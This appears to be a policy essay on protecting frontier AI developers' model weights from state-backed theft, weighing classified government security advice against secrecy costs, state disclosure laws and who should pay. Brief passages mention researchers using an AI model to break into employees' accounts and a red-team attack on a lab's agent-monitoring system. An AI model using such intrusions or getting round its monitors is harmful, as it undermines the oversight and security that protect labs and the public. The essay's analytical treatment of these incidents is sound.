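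On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

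That is a fair objection to the exact rating, because an outside assessor can miss defences that a company doesn't advertise, though he can miss holes too. The broader finding is hard to dispute because Anthropic had already conceded it. In its August risk report, the company wrote that its safeguards are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Sophisticated insiders and states using chains of previously unknown software flaws are out of scope, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the 186-page document. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

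In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and charged him with concealing an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. A court filing accuses him of using an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, he had also been in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters, and no court has ruled on the charge.

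Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had complained about security for years. Anyone with access to its main code repository could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In July, three outside researchers used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached that repository. OpenAI says it keeps its model weights and most sensitive work elsewhere and now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the sources said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

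Preventing these failures did not require a classified document. Limiting what each employee can read is ordinary advice, and RAND's level 3 is aimed at insiders. Both companies therefore still have public guidance to implement, and a classified annex would help them less until they do.

### What classified help could add against a foreign state

Public sources also outline what the higher levels would require. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, told the Financial Times that the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict what employees can see. She said this could slow their work, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

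In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October, it had built prototype environments with extreme security and was running its own workloads in them to measure how much productivity is lost, according to its public safety roadmap. A company at that stage knows roughly what to build but is less likely to know which parts to build first. Classified information about how a foreign intelligence service works would help it decide.

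A 2025 report on data centres by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, shows how much the missing detail can matter. It described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. The public version leaves out how the attack works, while White House officials received the full text, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China*. A manager who reads the public version learns that one of his thousands of components may be a serious vulnerability, but not which one, and finding it is most of the work.

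Government testers could find problems that a list of known methods would miss. Outsiders without clearances can also do this well. In early 2026 a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. But outsiders have to guess how a foreign intelligence service would attack, while an NSA team could imitate a particular service, including techniques nobody has published.

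A warning about a person is the help a company would find hardest to replace. If an intelligence agency had known that a foreign official was cultivating an engineer and had warned his employer, the company could have moved him off sensitive work before he hid anything. But a manager who acts on a classified warning can't show the engineer the evidence, and she may have trouble defending herself if he sues and turns out to be innocent.

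People in the field want this help. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere, and on a workshop that refined the results. Sharing threat intelligence and incident reports ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A national policy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI, which no company could carry out itself, ranked first for importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and the paper recommends more such testing. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

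### What a developer gives up

Clearance and citizenship rules shrink the team that can work on a classified fix, and the people who remain face limits on what they can publish. If a cleared engineer reads how a foreign service copies weights and a year later wants to publish a paper on protecting them, she will have to submit it for review and persuade an official that none of it came from the classified annex, even if she worked it all out herself. AI researchers care a lot about publishing, so some of the best may refuse the briefing. A company can keep a second team that has never seen the secret material, but that means paying two groups to work on the same problem.

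Companies that aren't briefed are also put at a disadvantage. The White House chose which firms to brief on its August framework, and a classified annex would similarly reach only some developers. A large company with a cleared site could learn of a weakness in some widely used hardware and quietly replace its own, while a start-up kept buying it. The briefed company may also win government customers because of its clearances. This can happen even if the NSA intends no favouritism, since it can only brief people who are cleared.

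Secrecy creates a different problem for customers and auditors, who may not be able to tell which security controls have limitations. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its model weights, such as requiring two people to approve access and limiting how much data can leave the network. Anthropic, rather than the government, redacted caveats on six of the ten and did not identify which six. A bank that relies on Anthropic's models therefore knows that most of the controls have some limitation but can't tell whether the two-person rule does. Anthropic could let the bank's auditor read the full text under a confidentiality agreement. If the NSA had classified a caveat, Anthropic could not share it that way, and the outside auditors promised in the September accord might have to mark that control as unchecked.

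The government that advises a developer also tests it, buys from it and sometimes restricts it. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist that kept its models out of the department's own use, while the Commerce Department was restricting foreigners' access to them. A developer that had come to depend on warnings from the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, would have to consider whether it might lose them before refusing a contract term or suing over a directive. It would also have told the NSA, whose work includes breaking into other people's computers, where its own defences are weakest.

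The exception in NSPM-11 for sharing threat intelligence with companies in dispute with the government reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because an agency head may decline to grant the exception. A developer would be safer if a statute entitled it to warnings regardless of any dispute with the government.

### When the government restricts a company's own work

The most serious thing a company could give up is control of its own discoveries. The clearest precedent is SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex Systems developed with money from USEC, an American enrichment company privatized in 1998. The process worried people trying to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because laser plants might be small enough to hide. In 2001 the Energy Department declared some of the companies' information Restricted Data.

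The companies kept the technology, and work continued in both countries under an agreement between their governments. General Electric took over the licence in 2006, and in 2012 the NRC licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina, but it was never built. Weak demand for uranium after the Fukushima accident explains that better than secrecy does. Still, scientists needed a clearance to work on the secret parts of an invention that private investors had paid for. Secrecy may even have helped the owners a little, since competitors couldn't study the process.

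No law lets an official do the same to model weights, but the government can classify work done under its own contracts and put secrecy orders on patent applications. If engineers copy a secret setting from an annex into their own design documents, those documents become classified, so a careless company could lose free use of part of its own work.

The government used export law in June. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department regularly sends chip companies letters telling them that they need a licence for particular foreign customers, and it does not publish them. Its letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth, and Bloomberg published it four days later. Harvard Law Review noted that nobody has settled whether a company "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and gets an answer, which is a large legal question to decide first in a private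 letter.

Informal pressure leaves even less of a record. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some frontier models, and that the arrangement is in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The testing scheme is voluntary, so a company could in theory release a model anyway, but it would be defying an agency that knows its weaknesses.

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold, who has written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy, argues that the government should nonetheless restrict the riskiest AI systems much more. He would treat these models and the methods for building them as state secrets, require clearances for the staff, and have the government audit the data centres. Medium-risk models would face lighter rules. His case is strongest for weights, which few people need to handle.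 It is weaker for methods, because researchers in several countries often find the same method within months, and classifying it would mainly stop American companies from using it freely.

### Publication duties in California and New York

Federal agencies ask developers to keep more information secret, but two states have passed laws requiring large developers to publish how they manage risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that train the largest models and earn more than $500 million a year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

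California's SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law more closely, and developers there may redact on much the same grounds.

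So a developer that adopts a classified control would not have to choose between breaking state law and breaking federal law. However, a note that a passage was removed because it is classified would reveal to readers, including foreign spies, that the company has received classified advice. The company would also have to keep the full text for five years, which it is not allowed to do without approved storage.

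A good lawyer would keep classified information out of the company's framework. Suppose a classified annex reveals that a foreign service obtains model weights by recruiting a single system administrator. The company can publish, in its own words, a rule that two people must approve every transfer of weights, and never write down why it adopted the rule. This works only if the NSA agrees that the rule itself is unclassified.

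Redaction can also make a true statement misleading. If a company describes a security control publicly but redacts the caveat that it covers only half of the machines, readers will overrate the control. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, though it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. A state lawyer investigating such a case could demand the company's own unredacted text but probably not classified federal information.

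Anthropic (2025) removed text from its pilot risk report if the text would make misuse easier or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the public benefit of publishing it. It gave METR the full version and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. An outside check on redactions is much more credible than a company's own assurance. METR could not check classified passages, however, unless its reviewers had clearances and the NSA agreed that they needed to know the contents.

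The same company shares the unredacted version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees. This probably keeps staff better informed, but it means the redactions protect against outside thieves and do little against the insiders RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report stolen model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it for years without causing such harm, the developer would have no duty under that provision to tell the state.

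### An example with invented numbers

The figures here are invented to show how the gains and costs compare. Suppose a foreign state has a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights of a developer's best model, and the theft would cost the developer $5 billion in lost business. A classified annex contains advice that would cut the chance to 6 per cent if the developer could apply all of it, but the clearance rules let it apply only 40 per cent of it.

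The full advice would remove four percentage points of risk, and 40 per cent of that is 1.6 points. The chance of theft therefore falls from 10 to 8.4 per cent, which is worth $80 million a year on a $5 billion loss.

The company must also count the cost of the advice. If a cleared site, extra staff and slower work cost $30 million a year, it makes a net gain of $50 million and should accept. If the advice also delays a new model by six weeks, at $20 million a week in lost sales, it loses $70 million that year and may well refuse. Anthropic had a delay of at least that length late in 2026, when it postponed training its next model while it improved safety and security, and moved more than 100 additional employees to that work. It also said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

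The country would lose more than the company would. A foreign government with the weights could use the model for hacking or weapons research without the developer's safeguards, and American companies would lose part of their lead. If this adds $20 billion, the total loss is $25 billion. The table shows how the yearly saving depends on how much of the advice the company can use.

| Share of the advice applied | Chance of theft | Saving to the company | Saving to the country, company included |
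|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 8.4% | $80 million | $400 million |
| 80% | 6.8% | $160 million | $800 million |
| All | 6% | $200 million | $1 billion |

The last column is too high if the agency briefs only one developer. A thief who can't rob that company may rob a rival whose model is nearly as good. If half of the prevented thefts move to an unbriefed rival, the briefed company still saves its $80 million, but the country saves only $200 million of the $400 million. The country therefore benefits more from advice that ten developers can use than from slightly more detailed advice for one.

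The example's result also depends heavily on its least certain number, the yearly risk. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say whether that risk is 2 per cent or 30, and the agencies may not know either, so a company's board has to decide how much to spend without knowing it. Even a rough unclassified estimate might be among the most useful things the NSA could publish.

### Who should pay

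Suppose the recommended changes cost a company $150 million a year but save it only $80 million. The company won't make them on its own, even though they would save the country $400 million, or $200 million if thieves steal from a rival instead. A government that wants the changes made can subsidise or require them.

A subsidy of just over $70 million would be enough to change the company's mind. Arnold favours federal co-investment, and Gekker and colleagues list public money for security that companies "cannot justify commercially" as one way to work together. But the company knows its own costs and the government doesn't, so the company has an incentive to ask for help with defences it would have bought anyway.

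Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also worked at the NSA, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". A company that profits from building something dangerous has a fairly weak case for asking taxpayers to guard it. Nuclear operators, for example, had to spend over $1 billion on security after 2001. A requirement also helps companies that are willing to improve their security but worry about falling behind. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so tense. If every American developer has to slow down by the same six weeks, none of them loses ground to the others, though they all lose ground to Chinese developers.

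Regulation and public funding suit different levels of security. Companies should pay for defences against criminals and ordinary insiders, as other businesses do, and RAND's 262 controls are specific enough to write into a rule. It is less reasonable to require a private company to defeat a foreign state's best effort at its own expense, just as shipping lines are not expected to fight navies. Public money makes more sense there, and the government would have to pay for vetting, testing and intelligence anyway.

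In the example, the NSA could save the country up to another $400 million a year, without a subsidy or a rule, by rewriting its advice so that the company could use 80 per cent of it instead of 40. The government has already paid to collect the intelligence, so the only further expense would be some analysts' time, though the risk of exposing a source would rise somewhat.
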